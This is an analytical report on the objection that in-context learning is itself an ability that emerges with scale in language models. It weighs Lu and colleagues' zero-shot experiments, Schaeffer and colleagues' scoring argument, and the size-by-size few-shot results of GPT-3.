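# The objection that in-context learning is itself an ability that emerges with scale

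## Emergent abilities and the claim that in-context learning explains them

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and predicts how it continues. Small models fail completely at some tasks that large ones can do, such as three-digit addition. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected dozens of such cases and called them "emergent abilities". Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) disputed that description in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* They argue that the models combine in-context learning, the capacity to do a task from examples in the prompt, with what they have memorised and what they know of language. This report calls that claim "the reduction". A common reply, which this report calls "the relocation objection", is that in-context learning itself appears or grows as models get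 larger, so the reduction only moves the emergence from the tasks to in-context learning.

### Models and prompts

Language models handle text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. What a model does with them depends on its parameters (also called weights), which are adjustable numbers. The larger models have billions of them. The parameters start out random. In training, a procedure runs the model over existing text, compares its prediction for each next token with the token that follows, and shifts the parameters slightly to make the right token more probable. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses in an explainer on emergence that nobody enters facts or rules of grammar by hand.

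"Scale" can refer to the number of parameters, the amount of training data, or compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training (counted in FLOPs). The three usually rise together, but they don't have to. For example, Wei and colleagues note that DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as Gopher, another DeepMind model, but took about the same compute to train.

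A model that has had only this training is a base model, and all it does is continue text. When Lu and colleagues gave base models ordinary multiple-choice questions, the models tended to carry on writing the quiz, with further answer options and sometimes further questions. To get an answer out of a base model, the user has to write something that the answer would naturally complete. Examples do this well:

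```
hot -> cold
tall -> short
early ->
```

This is a few-shot prompt, with two worked examples and a third item for the model to complete, probably with "late". *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made the method popular with GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 175 billion parameters, typically using 10 to 100 examples in the prompt. The method is called "in-context learning" because the model's parameters don't change, so whatever it learns about the task comes from the prompt. A zero-shot prompt has no worked examples, such as "The opposite of early is" or the instruction "Give the opposite of early".

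Brown and colleagues count a model that acts on a bare instruction as learning in context, while Lu and colleagues use the term only for learning from examples. From here on, "in-context learning" has the narrower meaning, extended only to other patterns in the prompt that a model can pick up. Under the wider meaning, a zero-shot instruction would still involve in-context learning, so the experiment below could not exclude it.

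Instruction tuning is further training on instructions paired with the desired responses. An instruction-tuned model, such as a chat assistant, will usually answer "Give the opposite of early" with "late", while a base model might well continue with another question, as if the prompt were a line from an exercise sheet.

### Three properties under one name

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a plot against training compute or number of parameters, performance stays near random guessing up to some threshold and then rises well above chance. On a set of arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (about 2 × 10²² FLOPs). On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same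 meaning in two sentences, even the GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters did no better than chance when given one example. Google's PaLM beat chance with 540 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues did not plot performance against the amount of data, because many model families use the same number of training tokens at every size.

This picture conflates three properties. The one-line definition covers only one, that the ability is absent and later present. CSET observes that the definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although Wei and colleagues rely on both. In 2023, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, defined emergent abilities by exactly those two properties, which it called sharpness and unpredictability.

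An ability can have some of these properties without the others. CSET gives the example of a professional basketball player, who can do things they could not do at age five, though nothing sudden happened in between. Whether an ability is absent at first and present later depends on the two ends of the curve, while abruptness depends on the curve's shape between them. Unpredictability depends on what someone who had tested only the smaller models could have forecast, and so partly on their forecasting methods.

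A short piece of algebra from Schaeffer and colleagues makes the difference between abrupt and unpredictable easier to see. Suppose that a model's average error in predicting a token, its loss, falls smoothly as a power of the number of parameters *N*. The loss is then (*N*/*c*)^α, with *c* a positive constant and α negative, and the probability of getting one token right is

*p*(*N*) = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α).

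The probability *p* of getting a single token right rises gently with *N*. If a test gives credit only when all *L* tokens of an answer are right, and the tokens are roughly independent, accuracy is about *p*^*L*. For a five-token answer, a *p* of 0.5 gives an accuracy of 3 percent, a *p* of 0.9 gives 59 percent and a *p* of 0.99 gives 95 percent. The plotted accuracy curve stays flat and then rises abruptly, but anyone who knew how *p* grew with *N* could have predicted it.

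Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that annotators had marked in BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 language tasks, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When they gave partial credit, the jumps in the GPT-3 family's arithmetic scores became smooth improvements. With more test questions, even the small models scored slightly better than chance, which casts doubt on the claim that the ability was absent in them. Wei and colleagues had already measured loss alongside accuracy on six BIG-bench tasks and found that loss improved at model sizes where accuracy was still flat, but they could not use this to predict where accuracy would start to rise. CSET adds that the smoother measures came only after people knew about the jumps, so it remained unclear whether anyone could have used them to forecast the jumps.

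So "in-context learning is itself emergent" is three claims, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

### The test without examples

Most of the abilities in Wei and colleagues' survey appeared when the prompt contained examples, which Lu and colleagues consider a confound. Nobody calls an ability emergent if the model was trained on the task. Lu and colleagues argue that examples in a prompt work rather like a brief training, so success with examples leaves open whether the model already had the ability. They therefore class in-context learning as a technique, not an ability. Testing models without examples avoids the confound and shows which jumps in performance remain.

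Lu and colleagues tested 20 models from four families (GPT, T5, Falcon and LLaMA) on 22 tasks. The models had between 60 million and 175 billion parameters and included both base and instruction-tuned models. Earlier work had called 17 BIG-bench tasks emergent in GPT-3. Lu and colleagues used 14 of these, leaving out three whose free-form answers were hard to score automatically. For comparison, they added seven randomly chosen BIG-bench tasks that had not been called emergent, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used both zero-shot prompts and few-shot prompts with five examples.

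The argument rests mainly on the zero-shot results of four base models from the GPT family: GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, GPT-2-XL with 1.6 billion, GPT-J with 6.7 billion and davinci, the base version of GPT-3, with 175 billion. Because base models handle questions badly, Lu and colleagues rewrote the prompts as sentences to complete, which listed the possible answers and ended with "but the correct answer is". For most tasks, a second program counted the model's output as correct if it was closer in meaning to the right answer than to any other option. Tasks with numbers or coded strings as answers required an exact match. A task counted as emergent if davinci did better than random guessing and this could not be predicted from the smaller models' results.

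| davinci, without examples | The 14 tasks that earlier work called emergent | The 8 comparison tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No better than guessing | 4 | 5 |
| Better, as the smaller models would suggest | 7 | 2 |
| Better, and not predictable from the smaller models | 3 (Hindu knowledge; marginally, Misconceptions and Strategy QA) | 1 (nonsense-word grammar) |

Lu and colleagues count two emergent tasks, nonsense-word grammar and Hindu knowledge. They set Misconceptions and Strategy QA apart because both have two possible answers, so guessing scores 50 percent, and davinci improved on guessing by less than 5 percent. Readers have often shortened this to "2 of 14". A LessWrong post about the 2023 preprint, *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, for instance, reports that only 2 of 14 previously emergent tasks hold up. That is wrong for the published version, because nonsense-word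 grammar was one of the eight comparison tasks, not one of the 14. Wei and colleagues had listed it among the abilities that improve smoothly with size. Of the 14, one is clearly emergent without examples, or three if the marginal cases count. The correction makes the headline result slightly stronger, but it also means that, oddly, one of the two clear cases is a task that nobody had called emergent before.

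Lu and colleagues do not consider either clear case a problem. They distinguish formal linguistic ability, the command of a language's rules and patterns, from functional linguistic ability, which includes the common sense, social understanding and reasoning needed to use language in the world. Picking out the verb in "The grilshaws bolheavened whincely" is formal. They classify questions about Hindu mythology as functional, but judged by hand that a model could answer all 50 of the questions they inspected from memory. Their finding that no functional ability emerges in davinci when in-context learning is excluded depends on setting aside three functional tasks, one as recall and two as too small to matter. Strategy QA is the hardest of these to set aside, since by their own count 23 of the 50 questions they inspected could not be answered from memory alone.

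### How far the result can be trusted

Several checks support the experiment. Instruction-tuned models given examples in the prompt reproduced the jumps in performance that others had reported, so the prompts and scoring could reveal emergence. The T5, Falcon and LLaMA models followed the same pattern as the GPT family, though Falcon and LLaMA were tested on only four of the 22 tasks.

They also reread 50 base-model outputs for each of 19 tasks to check whether the automatic scoring had missed correct answers. The automatic scoring had mostly been too generous. On nonsense-word grammar, the automatic score was 34 percent and the human score was 22, against 24 for guessing. This casts some doubt on one of the two clear cases, though 50 answers are too few to settle it. Hindu knowledge remained above guessing, at 54 percent against 25.

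One result from the reread sample is less reassuring. On Implicatures, where the model has to decide whether an indirect reply means yes or no, the automatic score was 58 percent and the human score was 6 percent. Guessing would score about 50 percent, so most outputs were probably not answers at all, in which case the low score reveals little about whether davinci could have worked out the right ones. Lu and colleagues reply that the base models generally understood what the prompts required. On a task about causal judgements, for example, they produced "yes" and "no". That may well be true of most of the tasks, but it cannot be true of modified arithmetic, one of the four earlier "emergent" tasks on which davinci did no better than guessing. In that task the model must work out from examples what an arrow between numbers stands for, so without the examples it cannot tell what the question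 is. Lu and colleagues drop the task from a later comparison for that reason.

Examples in a prompt may teach a model to do something it could not do, and they also show it which of its existing abilities the user wants. A zero-shot test of a base model removes both, so a failure could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it could not tell what the user wanted.

The verdicts on predictability also rest on few data points, since each extrapolates from three smaller models to a fourth with 26 times the parameters of the largest of the three. One of the four, GPT-J, comes from a different developer, the open-source group EleutherAI, and had different training data, so the four are not one model trained at different sizes. The exceptions also change slightly with the prompt format. When the models had to reply with the letter of an option, the only task with a notable and unpredictable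 gain was physical intuition, which had been predictable in the main test. Lu and colleagues attribute that gain to memory as well. These problems make the sorting of individual tasks look unreliable, but they don't undermine the broad finding that most of the jumps reported in 2022 are missing when a base model of this generation is given no examples, which looks solid.

### From the experiment to the reduction

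Most people use instruction-tuned models, which do many of these tasks without any examples. Lu and colleagues propose that these models use implicit in-context learning. Instruction tuning teaches a model to turn an instruction into the form that in-context learning needs, and the model then does the task through in-context learning. Their project page gives a deliberately naive illustration, in which a model asked for the product of two large numbers behaves as if it had first put a few worked multiplications in front of the question. They do not claim that models literally do this, and they leave the actual mechanism to future work. Their evidence is indirect. The tasks that a small instruction-tuned model solves without examples overlap with those that a base model solves with them.

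Given that hypothesis, in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge account for what the models can do, and no separate power of reasoning has emerged. Lu and colleagues conclude that if large models do not unpredictably acquire functional abilities, there is no reason to fear that the next larger models will have hidden dangerous ones, such as planning. The University of Bath's press release, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), went further and called language models "inherently controllable, predictable and safe". Iryna Gurevych, who led the team, was more careful in the same release. She said the results do not mean that AI poses no threat, only that the evidence does not support the supposed emergence of the complex thinking skills behind certain threats.

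The models in the experiment date from 2019 (GPT-2) to 2023 (LLaMA and Falcon), and none has more than 175 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues extend their findings to GPT-4 and to models of any size that still make things up or need careful prompting. They could not test GPT-4 because OpenAI never released its base version, but they expected the same result because GPT-4 also invented facts and contradicted itself in its reasoning steps. Those faults are weak evidence about where its successes come from, since a system can reason unreliably and still reason. For larger and later models, the claim that in-context learning explains emergent abilities is a prediction, and it depends on in-context learning continuing to grow predictably.

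## The objection, premise by premise

The relocation objection turns on how in-context learning itself grows. Set out as an argument, it runs like this:

1. Models succeed at the supposedly emergent tasks because they can learn in context, or because they follow instructions by the same mechanism.
2. Small models lack that capacity and large models have it.
3. Explaining emergent abilities by a capacity that is itself emergent leaves the emergence in place, one step back.

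Premise 1 is more or less the reduction without the parts about memory and linguistic knowledge. Anyone who raises the objection therefore accepts most of what Lu and colleagues claim, at least for the sake of argument. Doubts about whether their zero-shot test was fair to base models challenge premise 1 and belong to a different dispute.

Premise 2 is only that the capacity is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, not that it appears abruptly or unpredictably. If "emergent" in premise 3 means that nobody could have predicted the capacity, then premise 2 does not support premise 3, and the argument works only with added evidence about how in-context learning grows.

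### What follows from the premises

People can draw conclusions of very different strength from this argument. The weakest is that at least one emergent ability exists, namely in-context learning. A stronger one is that the reduction does not help predict which tasks the next models will solve. The strongest is that the reduction explains nothing.

Premise 2 is almost enough by itself to show that at least one emergent ability exists. Premises 1 and 3 are unnecessary, because it doesn't matter whether in-context learning explains success on BIG-bench or on anything else. The argument needs only the assumption that in-context learning is an ability and, if "emergent" is used in its full sense, that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller models. This conclusion is less damaging to Lu and colleagues than it sounds, because they already accept two emergent tasks and deny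 only that functional abilities emerge. Emergent in-context learning would threaten that claim only if its unpredictability carried over to the functional tasks.

The objector does need premise 1 to show that the reduction doesn't help with forecasting, since a surprise in in-context learning affects the tasks only if they depend on it. Premise 2 also has to be stronger, because the objector must show that nobody could forecast the growth of in-context learning from small models. Something can be absent at first and still be predictable, just as parents can predict fairly well when a newborn's first tooth will come through.

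The same conclusion can be reached without premise 2. Even if in-context learning grew along a perfectly regular curve, we would have to know how much of it logic puzzles require to predict that the next model will solve them. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025), which supports the reduction, says roughly that in-context learning gains expressive power as models scale up, until it reaches a critical point at which they can solve a specific task. Unless we can work out that point beforehand, we can't use even a smooth curve to predict when models will solve the task.

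The charge that the reduction explains nothing is hard to reconcile with premise 1, that models succeed *because* they can learn in context. If premise 1 is true, the reduction explains the successes but not why large models can learn in context. The charge would need a very demanding version of premise 3, on which an explanation is empty unless its starting point has also been explained. Few explanations would meet that standard. A doctor who traces forty cases of illness to one contaminated well has explained the cases, even if she doesn't know what contaminated the well. Lu and colleagues also did not offer to explain in-context learning (ICL). They write that "the specific mechanisms governing ICL do not impact our argument", since the case for testing models without examples depends only on the fact that examples work.

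### Who has raised it

Writers assume the objection more often than they argue for it. The clearest exchange about it is in the comments on the LessWrong post about the 2023 preprint. One reader disputed the preprint's claim that its results eased safety concerns. If most of the new abilities came from in-context learning, the reader argued, people could probably get much more out of existing models just by writing better prompts. The reader described rapid in-context learning as, in some sense, the models' main emergent ability. But in the same comment, the reader mentioned early signs that a cleverer architecture might produce rapid in-context learning in far smaller models, which counts against premise 2.

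Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath, who co-wrote the paper, agreed that in-context learning is "the only new 'ability' LLMs seem to be displaying", but he would not call it emergent in the sense of Wei and colleagues. He wrote that its "expressiveness" seems to increase with scale, though he did not specify whether he meant parameters, data or compute. He concluded that it is therefore predictable and does not imply that unknowable capabilities such as deception or planning will follow, and the reader agreed.

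The reader and Tayyar Madabushi could agree so easily because they meant different things by "emergent". The reader meant new and surprising, and Tayyar Madabushi meant impossible to extrapolate. Both can be right. The reader recalled that people had until recently considered in-context learning an impossible goal. If so, a regular curve drawn afterwards through models of different sizes would show only that somebody could have predicted in-context learning, not that anybody did.

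The Decoder, a news site, made a similar point about the work of Schaeffer and colleagues. Its report suggested that few-shot or in-context learning might be a real emergent ability, which their paper had not explored.

Other sources only list in-context learning among emergent abilities. Zhong (2026), in the lecture slides *Emergent abilities, prompting, and in-context learning*, gives it as a representative example. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, mention it in their abstract alongside advanced reasoning and coding. They also note a looser usage, in which "emergent" describes anything a model learns implicitly from next-token training. In-context learning is surely emergent in that sense, but that sense is unrelated to model size, so it doesn't support premise 2.

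The most direct published reply to Lu and colleagues is *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* by Havlík (2025), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences. His argument is related to the relocation objection but distinct from it. He reads Lu and colleagues as accepting an improvement as "truly" emergent only if it came from the model's internal states alone, with no contribution from in-context learning. He thinks this misconceives what a model is, because a network that is not transforming inputs into outputs is only a store of meaningless numbers. He adds that, at the level of single neurons, worked examples, instructions and questions are all just patterns of activity in the input layer. The examples cannot be identified as the cause at that level, so he concludes that the behaviour belongs to the model as a whole and is emergent.

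The point about neurons is not convincing. Lu and colleagues left the examples out of the prompt and found most of the jumps missing. This is an ordinary way to find out what a cause contributes, and it does not require finding the examples inside the network. Havlík is more convincing when he insists that the model is part of the cause. The same five examples can help one model a great deal and another not at all, so the difference must come from the models. This is close to premise 2. But he calls an ability "emergent" if nobody can deduce it from the behaviour of the network's individual neurons, and he applies the idea to a network that has learned to recognise cats. Quite small networks have emergent abilities in this sense, so his conclusion could be true even if premise 2 were false.

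Sympathetic summaries of the reduction usually include an answer to the objection. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) describe the reduction as the view that the abilities result from instruction tuning and a "(predictable) increase" in larger models' capacity for in-context learning. The word "predictable" is the whole reply to the relocation objection. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025), which compares instruction-tuned models with their base versions, concludes that greater scale makes models better at extracting what it calls priors from their training data, and does not lead to emergent behaviour. That ability still grows with scale, so the question of whether its growth is predictable applies here too.

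### Technique or ability

Lu and colleagues anticipated the objection in their paper. They divide what models gain with scale into abilities and techniques, and they class in-context learning and instruction tuning as techniques. They concede that techniques have less effect in smaller models and become steadily more effective in larger ones, and even that "prompting techniques and emergent abilities manifest within LLMs at a comparable scale". They treat this coincidence as a reason to test models without the techniques, but it is also close to premise 2. They argue that in-context learning is not emergent because smaller models show it too, "albeit to a lesser degree", and it is "thus predictable".

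Calling in-context learning a "technique" does little to show that it isn't an emergent ability. Lu and colleagues say they take the term "prompting techniques" from Wei and colleagues, who count a technique as an emergent ability if it does nothing, or does harm, until models reach a certain size. Their survey lists thirteen such techniques, with onsets ranging from 40 million parameters (fine-tuning a model to write out its intermediate steps in eight-digit addition) to 280 billion (adding explanations to the examples in a prompt). Instruction following is on the list at 68 billion. In-context learning in general is not, because Wei and colleagues used few-shot prompting as the setting for studying individual tasks. By their rule, it would qualify if examples were useless below some size.

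The distinction might rest on ordinary English instead of predictability, since a technique is something the user does and an ability is something the model has. Lu and colleagues define in-context learning as a technique in which someone supplies examples. But anyone can give examples to a tiny model. Whether the model benefits from them depends on its size, and this is a fact about the model, not the user. Lu and colleagues also treat in-context learning as an ability when they describe GPT-J as "capable of ICL".

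A better reason comes from comparing in-context learning to training. Tayyar Madabushi gave an example on LessWrong. A model trained on a large collection of sentence pairs can become very good at natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another. It does not thereby gain a general ability to reason, and it will probably do badly on other problems that require logic. If examples in a prompt work like brief training, success with them shows just as little about the model's inherent abilities.

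This is a reasonable argument for not crediting a model with a separate ability for each task it can do with examples, but it does not apply to in-context learning itself. Nobody set out to train GPT-3 to learn from examples. *LLM2IR* (2026), a paper on text retrieval, describes the capacity as a form of learning how to learn that models acquire "through language modeling alone". In-context learning therefore seems to pass the test that Lu and colleagues apply to abilities, which is above-random performance without explicit training. They might answer that ordinary text already amounts to training in it, and they cite work that traces in-context learning to the distribution of the training data. But ordinary text also contains plenty of arithmetic and reasoning, so the same answer would disqualify most of the tasks as abilities too.

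They also stress that the user directs in-context learning, whereas a hidden ability might appear without being prompted. That difference may well matter for safety, but it doesn't affect whether the capacity is emergent, because the definition doesn't depend on who is in control.

The distinction therefore depends on predictability, but "thus predictable" doesn't follow from "to a lesser degree" alone. Knowing that small models have a little of some capacity isn't enough to predict how much of it a model a hundred times larger will have. That requires measuring the capacity at several sizes and finding a curve that continues to hold. In their experiments with instruction-tuned models, Lu and colleagues say twice that in-context capabilities are known to increase a great deal with scale, but they give no figures there. If, as their standard implies, a faint trace in small models is enough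 to make a capacity predictable, then arithmetic was predictable all along, since Schaeffer and colleagues found such traces of it. In-context learning would then not be needed to explain its emergence away.

One of Lu and colleagues' own experiments is hard to reconcile with "to a lesser degree". Their evidence for implicit in-context learning is an overlap between GPT-J, given examples, and the much smaller instruction-tuned model Flan-T5-large (770 million parameters), given none. On 16 of 21 tasks, either both models did markedly better than guessing or neither did. Lu and colleagues chose Flan-T5-large because examples made no difference to its scores, which they took to mean that it was "too small for explicit ICL". This suggests that the model lacks explicit in-context learning altogether, but an instruction-tuned model may gain nothing from examples simply because the instruction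 has already told it what to do. The two models also differ in architecture and training data, so the contrast cannot be attributed to size alone.

The same experiment is a problem for the objection. Flan-T5-large, which has less than a billion parameters, solves a fair number of tasks from instructions. If it does so by the mechanism behind in-context learning, as Lu and colleagues propose, then a small model already has that mechanism, which goes against premise 2. If it does so in some other way, premise 1 is false for instruction following. Using much larger models also made little difference. When Lu and colleagues compared Flan-T5-large with instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3, which have more than 200 times as many parameters, again without examples, the results matched on 16 of 22 tasks. The relocation objection therefore looks more promising if it is limited to learning from examples.

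### Where in-context learning begins

If premise 2 were well established, one would expect rough agreement on how large a model has to be, but estimates published in 2026 still differ widely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) says that in-context learning originally emerged at around 100 billion parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) says that it emerges mainly above about 1 billion. *LLM2IR* gives no size. It says that few-shot and zero-shot learning "typically do not appear in smaller models", and then that they become reliable only with enough parameters and training data. These claims differ, because a model can have an ability without being reliable at it. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, is more careful and says only that, in the tests of GPT-3, the benefit of examples often grew with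 model size.

The figure of 100 billion may simply reflect the size of GPT-3, which would fit the word "originally". It is wrong as a threshold below which examples do nothing, because GPT-J gained from them at 6.7 billion. The survey by Wei and colleagues also suggests that there is no single threshold. Few-shot prompting starts to work at 7.1 billion parameters for recognising toxic comments, but only at much larger sizes for three-digit addition or Word in Context. Wei and colleagues warn that even these sizes are not fixed for each ability, and that better training data might lower them.

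The number of parameters is not all that matters, either. Chinchilla has fewer parameters than Gopher but used about the same compute, so it must have been trained on more text. *Large Language Models* reports that, with five examples in the prompt, Chinchilla averaged 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0. MMLU also tests knowledge, so it is not a clean measure of in-context learning. But the result shows that few-shot performance can improve while the number of parameters falls, so an onset defined only by the number of parameters is hard to interpret.

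The two 2026 figures could even describe the same curve. Roitman adds that in-context learning improves log-linearly, which normally means that each tenfold increase in size adds about the same amount. If *g* is the number of points that examples add to a model's score and *N* is its number of parameters, then

*g*(*N*) = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *N*,

with *a* and *b* constant. Suppose that *b* is 3 and that examples add 1 point at 1 billion parameters. They then add 4 points at 10 billion and 7 at 100 billion. Someone who counts any gain of at least 1 point as in-context learning will put its onset at 1 billion parameters, and someone who wants at least 7 points will put it at 100 billion. Nothing abrupt happens at either size, and anyone who had measured the models with 1 billion and 10 billion parameters could have predicted the result at 100 billion.

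## How few-shot performance grew with size in GPT-3

Anyone can check whether few-shot learning follows a regular curve like that, because Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 at eight sizes and published the scores of each. The models have 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. All eight have the same basic architecture, and each was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, so compute rises with the number of parameters. The smallest model had 2,400 training tokens per parameter and the largest fewer than two, so the results don't show how few-shot learning would have grown if the data had grown as well.

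Brown and colleagues tested every model with no examples, with one, and with as many as were useful and would fit into the prompt. The last condition used 50 examples for arithmetic and 100 for scrambled-word puzzles.

The eight GPT-3 models are unevenly spaced in size. Up to the seventh, each has at most 2.8 times as many parameters as the one before, but the eighth has more than 13 times as many as the seventh. That last step covers over a third of the range on the usual logarithmic axis. Performance could therefore improve steadily along that axis and still differ greatly between the last two models. With no model between them, it is impossible to tell from these results at what size the improvement happened.

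### Smooth tasks and tasks that jump

Brown and colleagues report "relatively smooth scaling with model capacity" for most tasks, with and without examples. Arithmetic is an exception, and they describe a significant jump in performance on it between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also reports the average score on 42 benchmarks. The average without examples rises steadily with the number of parameters, and the average with many examples rises faster. The paper takes this as a sign that larger models are better at in-context learning, but warns against treating the average as a rigorous benchmark. The average also hides jumps on single tasks, because a 70-point jump on one task raises it by less than two points.

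The individual tasks are more informative, especially the word puzzles, which Brown and colleagues invented because ordinary text was unlikely to contain them. In one, the model gets a word with a random symbol or space after each letter, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and has to write "succession". In another, letters from the end of the word are moved to the front, so "inevitably" becomes "lyinevitab". The table gives the percentage of correct answers without examples and then with many. The last column is for multiple-choice analogies from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, where guessing scores 20 percent.

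| Parameters | Removing symbols | Cycled letters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | SAT analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.0 → 0.1 | 0.6 → 4.6 | 0.7 → 2.0 | 0.1 → 0.2 | 35.6 → 30.5 |
| 350 million | 0.0 → 0.3 | 0.7 → 9.3 | 0.7 → 4.1 | 0.1 → 0.5 | 39.0 → 40.4 |
| 760 million | 0.1 → 2.2 | 2.9 → 10.7 | 0.7 → 3.5 | 0.1 → 0.3 | 45.2 → 42.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.0 → 4.2 | 0.0 → 14.5 | 0.9 → 4.5 | 0.1 → 0.6 | 44.1 → 40.6 |
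| 2.7 billion | 0.1 → 6.6 | 0.6 → 16.7 | 1.1 → 8.9 | 0.1 → 0.8 | 50.0 → 48.4 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.4 → 11.0 | 1.4 → 21.9 | 2.5 → 11.9 | 0.3 → 0.9 | 49.2 → 51.9 |
| 13 billion | 0.9 → 27.3 | 2.6 → 27.7 | 15.4 → 55.5 | 1.4 → 8.4 | 52.7 → 53.5 |
| 175 billion | 8.3 → 67.2 | 3.7 → 37.9 | 76.9 → 100.0 | 34.2 → 80.4 | 53.7 → 65.2 |

Few-shot scores on the cycled-letters task follow a log-linear curve almost exactly. A straight line fitted to the scores of the seven smaller models, against the logarithm of their parameter counts, predicts 38.0 percent for the largest model, which scored 37.9. The same method underestimates the largest model's scores on two other tasks. It predicts about 32 percent for removing symbols, where the model scored 67.2, and about 8 percent for three-digit addition, where it scored 80.4.

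A curve might have worked better than a straight line for the symbol task. Scores on that task rise fastest between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, by about 17 points per doubling of model size, and then by an average of about 11 points per doubling up to 175 billion. The final jump of 40 points looks dramatic mainly because the step in size is so large. Two-digit addition is harder to explain this way, since its few-shot score rises from 11.9 to 55.5 percent between two models that differ in size by a factor of less than two.

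Some of the jumps occur between small models. With 64 examples of translation from French to English, the model with 125 million parameters scores 5.0 on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a translation matches a human one, and the model with 350 million scores 25.5. Without examples both score below 3, so the examples help the larger model much more. But no GPT-3 model learned to reverse the letters of a word, and even the largest got only 0.4 percent right with 100 examples. These differences between tasks are hard to reconcile with the idea that in-context learning as a whole appears at a particular number of parameters.

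### The score and the gain

The relocation objection is about in-context learning, but a few-shot score also includes what the model could do without examples. Subtracting the zero-shot score from the few-shot score gives a closer measure of in-context learning. Brown and colleagues sometimes read their results this way. On the Winograd schemas, where the model has to work out which noun a pronoun refers to, the largest model scored 88.3 percent without examples and 88.6 percent with them. Brown and colleagues conclude that there is no clear in-context learning, though the few-shot score is high.

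The distinction matters most for arithmetic, the best-known case of a jump. Between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, the score without any examples rises from 1.4 to 48.3 percent on three-digit subtraction and from 15.4 to 76.9 percent on two-digit addition. A good part of the jump therefore doesn't come from better learning from examples.

This is awkward for the reduction as well as the objection. These are base models with no worked examples in the prompt, and Lu and colleagues expect functional abilities not to emerge in that setting. Memorization of particular sums probably doesn't explain the results either. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test and found 17. They found two of the 2,000 subtractions. The largest model also made mistakes such as failing to carry a one, as though it were calculating. The search covered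 only two ways of writing each problem, so it may have missed some, but memorization could explain the results only if it missed a great many.

On the SAT analogies, by contrast, the gain from examples itself seems to jump. Examples lowered the scores of four of the seven smaller models and added at most 2.7 points to the other three, but they added 11.5 points for the largest model. With 374 questions, a difference of two or three points could easily be noise, but 11.5 points is about 43 questions. This is probably the best evidence in the GPT-3 results that in-context learning grew abruptly, although there were no models between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the growth may have been gradual.

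Still, one problem with using the gain is that scores can't go above 100 percent. Examples add 40 points to the two-digit addition score at 13 billion parameters but only 23 at 175 billion, where the model gets every question right. The smaller gain doesn't show that the larger model is worse at learning from examples. Dividing the gain by the error rate without examples corrects for this, and the share of errors removed rises from 47 percent to 100. But on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, that share falls from 27 percent to 19 between the same two models. Examples can't supply facts that a model never learned, though they can show it what kind of answer to give.

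A large gain can also mean only that the model has learned to give one of the permitted answers. On Word in Context, all eight models score zero without examples, even though each question has only two possible answers. With 32 examples they score between 50 and 55 percent, about what guessing would achieve, so the gain is about 50 points at every size.

Word in Context is one of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The average gain on SuperGLUE grows from 9.6 points in the smallest model to 15.0 in the largest, and Word in Context accounts for more than six points of the gain in each of these two models. Without it, the average gain still grows with size, but the smallest model's gain is only about four points.

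The gain works best as a measure on tasks that a model can hardly do without examples but has plenty of room to improve on, such as the word puzzles. On cycled letters, no model exceeds 4 percent without examples, so the few-shot score and the gain are nearly the same, and both grow smoothly with model size. Brown and colleagues think that the models learn these puzzles from the prompt, though they can't be certain that the training data contained nothing similar. For other tasks, they leave open whether a model learns something new or recognises a task from training. Later researchers studied this question by flipping the labels in the examples.

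### Jumps that come from the scoring

Brown and colleagues gave no credit for an arithmetic answer with one wrong digit, so some of the jump may come from the scoring, as Schaeffer and colleagues argue. For a five-token answer, their formula gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Whole answer right | Wrong tokens per answer, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
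| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

Each step raises the chance of getting a token right by 0.2. The number of wrong tokens falls by one both times, so its plot is a straight line. But the exact-match score rises by 14 points and then by 42, so its plot shows an acceleration.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered to outside users on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, with two examples in the prompt. They scored the same outputs by exact match and by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct the output. Edit distance gives partial credit, and it produced the smooth curves. Exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

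A test with too few problems can also make a jump look larger. Brown and colleagues used 2,000 problems per task, so the lowest possible score above zero was 0.05 percent, or one right answer. Several of the small models scored exactly zero on four-digit and five-digit sums. Schaeffer and colleagues generated more problems and detected the small models' rare successes, while still counting only exact matches as correct.

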